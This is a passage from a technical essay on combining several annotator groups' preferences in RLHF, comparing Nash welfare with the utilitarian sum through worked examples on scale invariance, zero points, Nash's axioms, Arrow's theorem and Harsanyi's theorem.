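Every pair of gains is therefore as good as a pair in which Group 1 gains 1 and Group 2 gains the product of the two original gains. Since larger gains are better, the pair with the larger product is better. With more groups, we repeat this step until all gains but one equal 1.

Treating groups alike is a separate assumption, which a developer might reject if, for example, one group represents many more people. Rescaling doesn't change how a weighted product $\prod_g G_g^{w_g}$ ranks policies either, because a factor $a$ on one group's gains multiplies the result by $a^{w_g}$ for every policy. The ranking does depend on the weights, so somebody still has to choose them. Q overtakes P only if Group 2's weight is more than about 1.32 times Group 1's.

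### Exaggeration

Whether scaling up a group's utilities helps or hurts it depends on the sign of $p$. Under the sum, a group with larger numbers gets more of what it wants. Under maximin or a power mean with negative $p$, larger numbers make the group look well off, so its wishes count for less. Moulin points out that people therefore have a reason to exaggerate their utilities under the sum and understate them under maximin. Under the Nash product, they gain nothing by scaling their utilities up or down.

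His example is a group of people who share a radio. In a version with two stations, 60 people like only news and 40 like only jazz. Each person gets one unit of utility if their station plays all the time. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives news all the time, maximin splits the time equally, and Nash welfare gives each station time in proportion to its audience, 60% and 40%. Now suppose each jazz fan claims to enjoy jazz twice as much. Maximizing the sum then gives jazz all the time, because that yields 80 units and news all the time yields 60, while maximin cuts jazz to a third of the time. Nash welfare keeps the 60-40 split, because each jazz fan's contribution to the sum of log utilities changes from $\log t$ to $\log 2+\log t$, where $t$ is the share of time given to jazz, and the constant does not affect the choice of $t$.

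Moulin does not recommend this for every problem. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he finds the case for helping the fullest boat compelling, which is also the choice that maximizes total utility. If the stations carry news from home to people far away, he thinks equal time makes sense. Proportional sharing suits the radio example because the utilities there measure taste. Preferences about a language model's tone or format look like matters of taste too, but disagreements over dangerous medical advice may not be.

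Annotators who only choose between two responses cannot directly claim a strength of preference, but they can agree to answer more consistently, which tends to stretch their group's fitted scores. Multiplying all of the group's scores by the same factor does not help them under Nash welfare, but changing one score relative to the others can. If Group 2's annotators answered so as to lower P's score from 1.0 to 0.5 and leave Q's at 2.0, the products would be 1.5 for P and 2.4 for Q, and Q would win. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that procedures of this kind, including their own, need not be strategyproof, meaning that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences.

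### Nash's axioms

Nash arrived at the product by a different route. He took the set of all pairs of gains that two people could reach, including by tossing a coin between deals, and set three conditions for the pair they should agree on:

- No other reachable pair is better for both people.
- If some choice of units makes the set symmetric, so that swapping the two gains in any reachable pair gives another reachable pair, both people gain the same amount in those units.
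- If some deals become unavailable but the agreed one remains, the agreement stays the same. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Nash regarded two graphs that differ only in their units as the same problem, so he did not list scale invariance as a condition. Later accounts often list it with the other conditions. One example is *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on credit assignment in RLHF.

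We can follow his proof with P and Q. Nash rescales the gains so that the pair with the largest product becomes $(1,1)$. The best mixture of P and Q gives Group 1 a gain of 2.4 and Group 2 a gain of about 1.33, so we divide each group's gains by its gain from that mixture. P becomes $(1.25,\,0.75)$ and Q becomes $(0.5,\,1.5)$. Each pair adds up to 2, as does every mixture of the two.

No reachable pair adds up to more than 2. If one did, a small step from $(1,1)$ towards it would raise the product above 1, which is impossible because $(1,1)$ has the largest product. The set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. Within that square, only $(1,1)$ satisfies the first two conditions. By the third condition, removing the deals outside the original set does not change the agreement, so $(1,1)$ is also the solution for the original set.

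Nash illustrated the theory with Bill and Jack, who barter small possessions. In the trade with the largest product of gains, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, in units that Nash describes as arbitrary. Multiplying Jack's numbers by ten would not change which trade has the largest product. Maximising the sum of their utilities, however, would then give Jack everything the two own, except possibly a pen that both would value at 10.

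Groups of annotators do not bargain with each other, so Nash's assumption that the parties are equally skilled bargainers has no clear meaning for them. A developer therefore has to defend the axioms as standards for an impartial choice. Moulin's uniqueness result suits this purpose better because it concerns an arbitrator who ranks outcomes for everyone, without negotiation.

### The exchange rate at the optimum

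Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. If a small change in the policy alters group $g$'s gain by $\Delta G_g$, it alters the logarithm by about $\Delta G_g/G_g$. At the optimum, to a first approximation, no small change that the developer could make leads to an improvement:

$$\sum_g\frac{\Delta G_g}{G_g}\le 0.$$

Each group's change has a weight of one over its current gain, so a 1% rise in one group's gain offsets a 1% fall in another's. Shifting probability from Q to P adds 1.8 points to Group 1's gain for every point it takes from Group 2's. At the optimum, where the gains are 2.4 and 1.33, the proportional changes balance:

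$$\frac{1.8}{2.4}=\frac{1}{1.33}=0.75.$$

One could object that a developer who chose Nash welfare to avoid comparing the groups seems to be comparing them anyway. At the optimum, the policy trades 1.8 of Group 1's points for one of Group 2's, exactly as a weighted sum with that exchange rate would, and nobody has stated or defended that rate.

Shapley made the implied comparison explicit. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some rescaling of the players' utilities makes it both efficient, meaning the total is as large as possible, and equitable, meaning the profit is shared fairly. Rachmilevitch, citing the 1969 version of Shapley's paper, states that in bargaining the Nash solution is the only scale-independent solution that is both utilitarian and egalitarian in some choice of units. In the rescaled figures for P and Q, for example, $(1,1)$ has the largest reachable sum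 and is also an equal split. Nash had noticed the special case in which money serves as both people's utility, where his solution maximises their total profit and divides it equally.

Defenders of Nash welfare can accept all this and reply that the rate is a result of the method, so nobody has to measure it beforehand. In the summary of a later printing of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, Shapley likewise described the comparisons as implicit in the solution. The rate of 1.8 is the number of points Group 1 gains for each point Group 2 loses as the mixture shifts from Q toward P. If Group 1 scored P at 4.8 instead of 3.0, Nash welfare would give P five-sixths of the time and the rate would be 3.6. If Group 2's scores tripled, the rate would fall from 1.8 to 0.6, exactly offsetting the change of unit. A utilitarian developer has to set the rate before looking at the responses,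 whereas under Nash welfare it follows from the responses and the zero points.

The reply answers the charge that Nash welfare relies on a hidden measurement, but it does not show that the resulting rate is fair. The rate doubled when P's score changed, even though the comparisons cannot show that Group 1 came to care more or less about anything. *Non Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* raises a related doubt about Shapley's method for larger games. It constructs an economy in which a solution with positive weights treats two identical agents differently, and questions whether such weights are a meaningful comparison of utility. Nash welfare with equal exponents avoids that result, because two groups with identical scores and zero points have equal gains under every policy. Even so, the 1.8 is not evidence about how much each group cares.

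### Products of Bradley-Terry strengths

A developer can multiply the wrong numbers and lose the invariance without noticing. The Bradley-Terry model has a second common form, which gives each response a positive *strength* instead of a score. If $s=e^{r}$, the logistic formula becomes

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\frac{s(x,y)}{s(x,y)+s(x,y')}.$$

Adding $c$ to all of a group's scores multiplies its strengths by $e^{c}$, so comparisons determine those strengths only up to a positive factor. That factor doesn't affect how Nash welfare ranks the options, so the groups need no common unit. It doesn't follow that multiplying the groups' strengths solves the whole identification problem, or that it removes the need for a zero point.

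For a single prompt, the product of strengths is indeed immune to shifts. But the temperature divides the scores, so in terms of strengths it acts as a power. Tripling Group 2's scores cubes its strengths, which is not a rescaling. For single responses, moreover,

$$\prod_g s_g(x,y)=\exp\Big(\sum_g r_g(x,y)\Big),$$

so the product of strengths ranks responses exactly as the sum of scores does. In the original units it is about 54.6 for P and 24.5 for Q. After the tripling, it is about 403 for P and 1,339 for Q, and Q wins, just as it does under the sum. A developer who multiplies strengths to avoid choosing a common unit is applying the utilitarian rule, with all its dependence on that unit.

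If the policy randomises, the product of average strengths can rank policies differently from the sum of average scores. Giving P and Q half the time each produces average strengths of about 11.7 for Group 1 and 5.05 for Group 2. Their product is 59.1, which is higher than P's 54.6, but the sum of the average scores is 3.6, which is lower than P's 4.0. Averaging strengths over several prompts adds another problem, because a separate shift for each prompt changes how much that prompt contributes to the group's average. The product's ranking of policies is then unaffected by shifts only if each group has the same shift for every prompt.

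## The zero point that Nash welfare still needs

The proof that Nash welfare needs no common unit assumed a fixed zero point for each group, but comparisons don't determine that point. Suppose the developer adds 2 to all of Group 1's scores, which changes no predicted choice. P now scores 5.0 with Group 1 and 1.0 with Group 2, while Q scores 3.2 and 2.0. If the developer treats the scores as gains and multiplies them across groups, P wins by 3.0 to 2.4 before the shift, but Q wins by 6.4 to 5.0 after it.

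The best mixture moves as well. If the policy gives P with probability $t$ and Q otherwise, the product is

$$(3.2+1.8t)(2-t)=6.4+0.4t-1.8t^2,$$

which is largest at $t=1/9$. Before the shift, the best share for P was two-thirds.

Since Nash welfare weights a group's points by one over its current gain, adding 2 to Group 1's scores makes its points count for less. A shift of 0.6 ties P and Q, and any larger shift makes Q win. Under the sum, a shift raises every policy's total by the same amount, so P still leads by 0.8. Zhong and colleagues call this property *independence of individual zeros* and note that, among the power means, only the sum has it.

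Some ways of setting the zero give absurd results. If the developer makes each group's scores sum to zero, the products are 0 for P, -0.2 for Q and 1.4 for S. S has the largest product even though both groups like it least, because its two negative scores multiply to a positive number.

### Why something has to be added

No formula can avoid the need for a zero point or some other extra information. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that if a rule for combining people's rankings of outcomes into one social ranking meets a few mild conditions, one person dictates the result. Sen proved in 1970 that this still holds when the rule can use people's utilities, if those are known only up to a separate shift and scale for each person. A developer who has fitted a reward model to each group but does not know the groups' temperatures has only this much information.

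Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state the theorem for rules that rank two outcomes using only people's utilities in those outcomes. Suppose such a rule prefers any outcome that is better for everyone, small changes in utility never cause large changes in its ranking, and shifting and rescaling each person's utility separately does not change the ranking. Then the rule must follow one person's utility and ignore everyone else's. If it must also treat people alike, no rule meets these conditions, even if the one about small changes is dropped.

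Each person contributes only two numbers to a comparison of two outcomes. Shifting and rescaling can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, so the size of the gap between them carries no information. The rule can therefore use only who prefers which outcome, and Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

With two groups, a short argument shows the contradiction. Subtracting 1.2 from Group 1's scores and dividing by 1.8 gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0. Subtracting 1 from Group 2's scores gives P a score of 0 and Q a score of 1. P now gives the groups $(1,0)$ and Q gives them $(0,1)$, so a rule that treats the groups alike must rank P and Q equally. The same steps work for any two outcomes on which the groups disagree. Suppose an improved version of P scores 3.5 with Group 1 and 1.5 with Group 2 on the original scales. The groups also disagree about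 this version and Q, so the rule must rank it equal to Q, and therefore equal to P, even though both groups prefer it to P.

Blackorby and Bossert conclude that reasonable rules require comparisons of well-being between people. Nash welfare offers a different way out, which is to let a third outcome into the comparison of the first two. If S is the zero point, each group contributes three numbers, and a shift and a scale can fix only two of them. What survives is the ratio between the group's gains from P and from Q:

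$$\frac{r_1(P)-r_1(S)}{r_1(Q)-r_1(S)}=2.5,\qquad \frac{r_2(P)-r_2(S)}{r_2(Q)-r_2(S)}=0.5.$$

The product of the two ratios is 1.25, which is more than 1, so P wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify such ratios whatever each group's temperature, as long as S is a response that annotators can judge.

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, built a theory of social choice on this idea. Their fundamental assumption is that a distinguished alternative, the origin, is among the worst states for everyone in the society. They set out criteria that a reasonable welfare function should meet and proved that the Nash product, with gains measured from the origin, meets them. When gains are measured from a common origin, the same percentage gain counts equally for each person, but people need not be equally well off at the origin.

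The drawback is that the choice between P and Q now depends on S, a response that nobody may want to give. Suppose Group 1 comes to dislike S more, and its score for S falls from 0 to -2 while its scores for P and Q stay the same. Its gains become 5.0 for P and 3.2 for Q, and Q wins with a product of 6.4 against 5.0. The opening example had the same products, but here the annotators have changed their minds, and their comparisons would show it. Blackorby and Bossert's framework rules out this dependence by assumption. A defender of Nash welfare has to argue that the zero point should have this influence, and how convincing that is depends on which zero the developer picks.

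### Measuring gains from the reference policy

One candidate is already part of the training procedure. The developer can set each group's zero at the value that the group gets from the reference policy, $d_g=V_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The gain is then

$$G_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_g(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_g(x,y)\Big].$$

Replacing the group's scores $r_g(x,y)$ with $a_g\,r_g(x,y)+c_g(x)$ does not change how Nash welfare ranks policies. Here $a_g$ is any positive number, and $c_g(x)$ may differ from prompt to prompt. Both inner averages include the added $c_g(x)$, so it cancels for each prompt. The factor $a_g$ only rescales the group's gains, which does not affect the ranking. The ranking therefore does not depend on the shifts that comparisons leave undetermined or on the unknown units. In the example, adding 2 to Group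 1's scores also raises its score for S to 2, so the gains are still 3.0 from P and 1.2 from Q, and P still wins by 3.0 to 2.4.

The constants cancel only if the developer evaluates both policies on the same prompts. If the developer evaluated the trained policy on one sample of prompts and the reference policy on another, the constants would have different averages in the two samples, and the difference would remain in the gain.

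The value of any fixed policy, not just the reference policy, can serve as the zero, because it shifts and scales with the group's scores. In *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019) use a random assignment as the zero in a problem where each person must receive one house. They cite invariance to shifts and scales as an advantage, since nobody has to report values on a particular scale. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues also describe a version of Nash welfare that subtracts each party's own zero and has the same two invariances.

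Research on training a single model for several tasks or groups often measures gains from the current model, a zero point similar to the reference policy. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes earlier work by Navon and co-authors in which the tasks bargain over each update to the model's parameters, and the disagreement point is no update. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024) uses the same disagreement point for bargaining between groups. Since the zero point moves with every update, the final model need not maximise the product of the groups' total gains over the original model.

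### What each zero favours

More than one zero point is immune to shifts. To compare some candidates, suppose the model can also refuse to answer, and that Group 1 scores a refusal at -0.6 and Group 2 scores it at 0.5. Both groups prefer P and Q to a refusal, but Group 2 minds a refusal much less. The possible responses are now P, Q, S and the refusal, and the reference policy still gives S.

| Zero point | Group 1's zero | Group 2's zero | Product for P | Product for Q | Best share of P in a mixture with Q |
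|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 67% |
| Each group's worst response | -0.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| A random one of the four | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Refusal | -0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 25% |

All four rows use the same comparisons, and shifting or rescaling a group's scores would change none of their results, yet they don't all give the same result for P and Q. A higher zero helps a group because it makes the group's measured gains smaller, which gives each point more weight. Similarly, in bargaining, a party with a good fallback can hold out for better terms.

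**Refusal.** A refusal is the most literal version of a disagreement point, since an assistant whose users cannot agree on an answer could decline to give one. Using it as the zero point favours groups that do not mind refusals. Almost everyone would mind being refused a recipe, but a cautious group may regard a refusal to answer a question about a dangerous chemical as nearly ideal, and then it gets most of what it wants in the answers too. A group can also gain by pretending to mind refusals less than it does. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* mentions that players may treat the disagreement point strategically, because improving it strengthens their position. If Group 1's annotators answered as though a refusal scored 0.5 with them instead of -0.6, the best share of P would rise from 25% to 56%.

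**The worst response.** Setting each group's zero at its worst response comes closest to Nakamura and Kaneko's origin, but they assumed a single state that is among the worst for everyone. In the table, Group 1's worst response is the refusal and Group 2's is S, so the two zeros come from different outcomes. A model can also produce endless bad text, and a single extreme response can move the zero a long way. Suppose the model could give a fifth response that scores -10 with Group 1 and 0.5 with Group 2. P's product becomes 13 and Q's 22.4, and the best policy always gives Q. Group 1 loses its influence because it detests a response that neither group wants. The reward model's scores are also least reliable for such responses, which annotators rarely see.

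Some researchers use this zero in negotiations, where the list of outcomes is short and the payoffs are known. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) studies language models that trade fruit and schedule meetings, and sets the value of "no deal" at each player's minimum possible payoff minus 0.001.

**A random response.** Setting the zero at a random outcome seems neutral, and it suits Abebe and colleagues' housing problem, where everyone has an equal claim to every house and nobody can be left without one. But it has implications they call counterintuitive. If everyone prefers the same house and is indifferent among the rest, each person gets the same chance of that house, even if one of them values it slightly more than the others and another values it a hundred times more. With language models, it is also unclear what counts as a random response. Drawing words at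 random gives gibberish. Drawing from a list of candidate responses makes the zero depend on the list, and adding a duplicate of P to the four responses above would raise P's best share from 48% to 58%. Drawing from the reference policy avoids both problems, but then the zero is the reference policy's value again.

Setting the zero at **the reference policy** protects what each group already has. Suppose the reference policy gave Q half of the time and S the other half. The zeros would be 0.6 for Group 1 and 1.0 for Group 2, and the best share of P would fall from two-thirds to one-third. Group 2 would get more from the trained policy because the reference policy already favoured it. The reference policy has usually learned from text and demonstrations that represent some groups more than others, so this zero can preserve an existing imbalance and make it look like an entitlement. In its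 favour, the developer can easily sample from the reference policy, annotators have often judged similar responses, and no group has to accept a model that serves it worse than the one before.

One option is to set each group's zero at what it could get alone. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies groups that share information while a learning system tries out different actions, and it sets each group's zero at roughly the best that group could do if the groups shared no information. This makes sense when cooperation can leave every group better off than it would be alone, but a single policy for groups that disagree may not be able to do that. If each group could have its own model, Group 1 would always get P and Group 2 would always get Q. The zeros would then be 3.0 and 2.0, and no shared policy could reach both.

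Switching to another bargaining rule does not avoid the choice of zero point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as equalising the parties' gains, measured from the same fallback, as fractions of the best that each could obtain. With the zeros at S, it gives P about 55% of the time. If Group 1's scores rise by 2 and the zeros stay at 0, P's share falls to about 42%. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules for agents that bargain over policies, and both formulas subtract a disagreement value for each player.

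Of these candidates, the reference policy seems the most practical default for a language model. Its main drawback is moral, and the developer can partly address it by choosing the reference carefully. Mathematically, the model that defines the zero can differ from the one in the KL penalty, so a developer could, for example, use an earlier or more balanced model for the zero.

### When no policy benefits every group

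The product of gains is a sensible measure only for policies that leave no group below its zero point. Abebe and colleagues therefore require every gain to be at least zero, and the bargaining version in Zhong and colleagues' appendix requires every gain to be positive. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly requires, in its definition of a bargaining problem, that at least one feasible outcome give every party at least as much as its fallback.

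Some zeros fail this condition. If the zero were a refusal and Group 2 scored it at 2.5, higher than any answer, then under bargaining theory the groups would not agree, and the model would refuse even if Group 1 badly wanted an answer. With the reference policy as the zero, the condition always holds, because the developer can keep that policy and leave everyone where they were.

That may also be all the developer can do. If the reference policy always gave Q, moving towards P would hurt Group 2 and moving towards S would hurt both groups, so Nash welfare would keep Q. The same happens if the developer trains the model in rounds and resets the zero each time. After the first round in the original example, the policy gives P two-thirds of the time. Any further change would make one of the groups worse off, so a second round that used this policy as its zero would leave it unchanged.

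The veto becomes more troublesome as the number of groups grows. Suppose a third group already gets its highest possible value from the reference policy. One change would give the three groups gains of 3, 1 and 0, and another would give them 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Both products are zero, so the Nash product ranks both changes equal to doing nothing, even though the first two groups would gain ten times as much from the first change as from the second.

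A natural repair is for the developer to first find the groups that can gain without pushing anyone below zero, and then maximise the product of those groups' gains while keeping every other group at or above its zero. The first step is well defined if the policy may randomise. If one acceptable policy benefits Group 1 and another benefits Group 2, a mixture of the two benefits both groups and harms nobody. The repaired rule would choose the first of the two changes above. Shifts and scales still don't affect the rule, because neither can change whether a gain is positive.

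Averaging over prompts before taking the product makes it easier to satisfy everyone. Suppose a change brings Group 1 a gain of 3 and Group 2 a loss of 1 on half the prompts, and the reverse on the other half. The change hurts one of the groups on each prompt, but both gain 1 on average. A developer who took the product separately for each prompt would reject the change. For a language model that answers many unrelated prompts, averaging first seems more reasonable than the run-by-run evaluation that Fan and colleagues prefer, although a group that loses on the prompts it cares most about may disagree.

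A group's veto is a strong power even when its zero is measured perfectly. Nash welfare forbids a change that would slightly hurt one group, even if the change would help everyone else a great deal and maximizing the sum would allow it. A developer who dislikes this can lower the zeros to make room for such changes, but the size of each reduction has to be in some unit.

### A fixed positive constant

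The main results of Zhong and colleagues use a different method. They assume that a party's reward has the form

$$R_m(x,y)=\theta_m\cdot\phi(x,y)+C_0,$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the prompt and response, $\theta_m$ is the party's list of weights, and $C_0$ is a fixed positive number that is the same for every party. They bound the lengths of $\theta_m$ and $\phi$ by $B$ and $L$. The learned part therefore lies between $-BL$ and $BL$, and choosing $C_0>BL$ makes every reward positive. Products and geometric means are then well defined for every policy, and the zero stays a fixed distance away from all the values, which the proofs of their guarantees rely on. Zhong and colleagues state openly that the constant cancels from every comparison, that different constants may select different policies, and that their guarantees hold for the constant chosen.

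The constant also affects the scale invariance. Adding $C_0$ to a learned score puts the zero at $-C_0$. Rescaling a party's whole reward, including the constant, as the scale proof requires, would leave the ranking unchanged. But a change in a group's temperature rescales only the learned part and leaves the developer's constant as it was.

If the scores of P and Q are the learned parts and the developer adds 10 for both groups, P's product is $13\times11=143$ and Q's is $11.2\times12=134.4$, so P wins. If Group 2's annotators chose with a third of the randomness, its learned scores would triple. With the constant still at 10, P's product would be $13\times13=169$ and Q's would be $11.2\times16=179.2$, so Q would win. If Group 2's constant tripled too, the products would be 429 and 403.2, and P would still win. Keeping the constant fixed therefore removes the scale invariance that was the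 reason for using Nash welfare.

In fact, the rule is now close to the sum. For a constant $C$ that is large compared with the learned scores $r_g$,

$$\sum_g\log(C+r_g)\approx n\log C+\frac{1}{C}\sum_g r_g.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the ranking follows the sum of the scores, and the omitted terms shrink faster than $1/C$. In the example, adding $C$ to both groups' scores makes the best share of P $(0.8C+2.4)/3.6$, capped at 1. This share rises from two-thirds at $C=0$ to 1 at $C=1.5$, and for larger $C$ the rule gives P, as the sum does. After the tripling, the best share is $(7.2-1.2C)/10.8$ until it reaches zero at $C=6$, and it stays at zero for larger $C$. At $C=10$, the rule therefore agrees with the sum both before and after the tripling, even if the policy may randomise.

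How close Zhong and colleagues' rule comes to the sum depends on how far $C_0$ exceeds $BL$. The weight of a party's points is one over its value, so the weights of two parties can differ at most by a factor of

$$\frac{C_0+BL}{C_0-BL}.$$

If $C_0$ is ten times $BL$, the factor is about 1.22, and the rule can give a badly served party only slightly more weight than a well served one. If $C_0$ is barely above $BL$, the factor can be very large. Their own example, in which B is the compromise between A and C, shows how adding a large constant weakens the rule. With no constant, B scores 1/2 with each half of the population, so its product is 0.25, while A and C have products of zero. With 10 added to every score, B's product is 110.25 and the others' is 110. B still wins, but by only 0.2%, so a small error in the scores could reverse the result.

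The choice of features also affects the zeros. Subtracting a fixed vector $v$ from the features of every response leaves the differences between responses, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. But it lowers party $m$'s rewards by $\theta_m\cdot v$, which is a different amount for each party. The features of a pretrained network have no natural centre, so a common $C_0$ does not give the parties a meaningful common zero. A developer could remove this dependence by subtracting the average features of the reference policy's responses to each prompt. The learned part of every party's reward would then average zero under the reference policy, and $C_0$ would be the only remaining departure from the reference-policy version of Nash welfare.

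### Small constants and floors

Many implementations maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so programmers often add a small constant to each gain, as *TriAlign* does for numerical stability. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* gets the same effect by subtracting 0.001 from the minimum payoff. The constant is a small version of $C_0$, and it does little harm while all the gains are much larger. With 0.01 added to both groups' gains, the best share of P in the original example moves from 66.7% to 66.9%.

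When a group gains almost nothing, the small constant added to prevent a software error can change which policy is selected. Suppose one policy gives Group 1 a gain of 4 and Group 2 nothing, while another gives them gains of 0.5 and 0.05. The true products are 0 and 0.025, so Nash welfare selects the second policy. With 0.01 added to each gain, the products are about 0.040 and 0.031, and the first policy wins. With 0.001 added, they are about 0.004 and 0.026, and the second wins again. If the developer keeps the constant at 0.01 but multiplies Group 2's scores by ten, the second policy also wins, by 0.26 to 0.04. Whether Group 2 is left with nothing therefore depends on the size of the constant and the unit of Group 2's scores.

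A floor, which replaces any gain below some small number with that number, has a worse side effect. Below the floor, the logarithm is constant, so training receives no signal to help the groups that Nash welfare is supposed to protect most strongly. An added constant keeps the signal. With 0.01 added, a group with no gain has a weight of 100, whereas a group with a gain of 1 has a weight of about 1. The added constant still fails if a gain falls below -0.01, so the developer needs a separate rule for policies that leave a group worse off than its zero.

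Both devices can keep the scale invariance if the developer expresses them in each group's own unit. For example, the constant for group $g$ could be 1% of $s_g$, the standard deviation of the group's scores over the reference policy's responses. Tripling the group's scores would then triple its constant too, and the whole product would change by the same factor for every policy. The same adjustment works for a large constant, but with a different result. If the developer adds $C s_g$ to each group's gain and makes $C$ large, the ranking approaches that of

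$$\sum_g\frac{G_g(\pi)}{s_g},$$

which is a utilitarian sum in which each group's spread of scores serves as its unit.

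## The case for the sum: calibrating a common unit

A utilitarian would start from such a sum instead of reaching it by adding a large constant to a product. On this view, the developer should openly choose a unit and add up the groups' values, because addition is the only way to combine them that meets a few modest conditions on choice under uncertainty.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In the paper's abstract, he accepted that the older idea of welfare, as a sum of utilities that people can measure and compare by intuition, had not survived criticism from the Pareto school of economics. His theorem arrives at a sum without assuming one. It has three conditions, as Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states it:

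- Each person's preferences among gambles follow expected utility theory, so the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The social ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society.

Social utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W=\sum_g a_g u_g+b.$$

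If society also prefers any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the weights are positive.

The example with P, Q and S shows why. Treat each group as one person and its scores as utilities, and set the social utility of S at zero. Whatever social utilities P and Q have, two weights will reproduce them:

$$3a_1+a_2=W(P),\qquad 1.2a_1+2a_2=W(Q).$$

The same weights are right for every mixture of P, Q and S, since all the utilities are averages over outcomes. Now add a response T that scores 2.1 with Group 1 and 1.5 with Group 2. A policy that gives P half the time and Q half the time has exactly those values, so both groups are indifferent between it and T. Society must be indifferent too, and therefore

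$$W(T)=\tfrac12W(P)+\tfrac12W(Q)=2.1a_1+1.5a_2.$$

T's social utility is the same weighted sum. A similar comparison works for any other response.

Nash welfare breaks the second condition because it ranks the mixture of two-thirds P and one-third Q, with a product of 3.2, above both P and Q. The expected utility of a mixture always lies between the expected utilities of its parts. Defenders of Nash welfare can reply that the mixture is better because it gives something to both groups. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) cites Diamond's 1967 paper among those that reject the axiom behind this condition. The reply has some force for language models, because a model that answers thousands of prompts divides its answers between the groups much as the radio divided its airtime. Expected utility theory is more convincing for a single gamble than for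 a division like this.

The third condition is also more questionable than it looks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, two people either both win or both lose. In the second, exactly one of them wins. Each person has an even chance of winning in both cases, so the theorem treats the two arrangements as equally good, although the second is certain to leave one person worse off than the other. Some critics accept the condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles.

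In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use Harsanyi's theorem to justify learning the average utility of a population of users who disagree. They note that Harsanyi's utilities describe preferences among gambles, while theirs describe preferences among definite responses. Group 1's scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0 are utilities in Harsanyi's sense only if its members are indifferent between getting Q for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of S. Annotators don't normally face that choice. Nash's bargaining theory uses the same kind of utility, so this mismatch is no reason to prefer either the sum or Nash welfare.

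Another objection, from Sen, is that the theorem adds up utilities, which need not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Total utility is then higher when two people have five units of well-being each (about 4.5) than when one has ten and the other has none (about 3.2). Unlike classical utilitarianism, this rule gives priority to the worse off. The theorem therefore supports adding some measure of how well things go for each group, but choosing the measure requires a further argument.

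### The sum needs ratios of units

The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that each person's unit is arbitrary, so we can build the weights into the units and write an unweighted sum. Choosing weights is therefore equivalent to choosing units. For example, tripling Group 2's weight has the same effect as tripling its scores.

Sen also objected that the weights might depend on the utilities being added, which would make the result a poor foundation for utilitarianism. Mongin answers by applying one rule to every possible set of utility functions and requiring that the ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities for those two. The weights are then the same for every set, and a further symmetry condition makes them equal. But because the weights are fixed, if one group's utilities triple, the rule treats that group as caring three times as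 much, so the utilities must be in comparable units before anyone applies it.

Suppose each group's values change by a scale $s_g>0$ and a shift $c_g$. The new sum is

$$\sum_g\big(s_gV_g(\pi)+c_g\big)=\sum_g s_gV_g(\pi)+\sum_g c_g.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so shifting each group's scores separately doesn't change the ranking. A utilitarian developer needs no zero point or reference policy to measure gains from, no group has a veto, and negative scores are not a problem. The scales $s_g$ matter unless they are all equal. Even then, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on a policy trained with a KL penalty as dividing $\beta$ by ten. With $n$ groups, the sum therefore needs $n-1$ ratios between units, while Nash welfare needs $n$ zero points.

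The utilitarian sum favors Q when one of Group 2's points is worth more than 1.8 of Group 1's. Tripling Group 2's scores raised the exchange rate above that threshold, so the utilitarian choice changed from P to Q. The developer therefore only needs to know whether the rate is above or below 1.8.

The economics paper *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines a set of utilities as comparable when they can all be expressed in one common unit, and shows that a planner who satisfies Arrow's conditions will then maximise their sum. It also shows that even valuations in money at common reference prices can fail this test, and that adding them can reverse the conclusion.

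### Four ways to set the unit

The simplest option is to add the fitted scores unchanged, which assumes that all the groups have the same temperature. One point in any group is then the gap at which annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. This resembles an old proposal, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace to Edgeworth and Bentham, to measure pleasure in units of the smallest noticeable difference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this measure, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. Similarly, a group whose annotators are more careful or know the subject better has more influence on the sum, whether or not it cares more.

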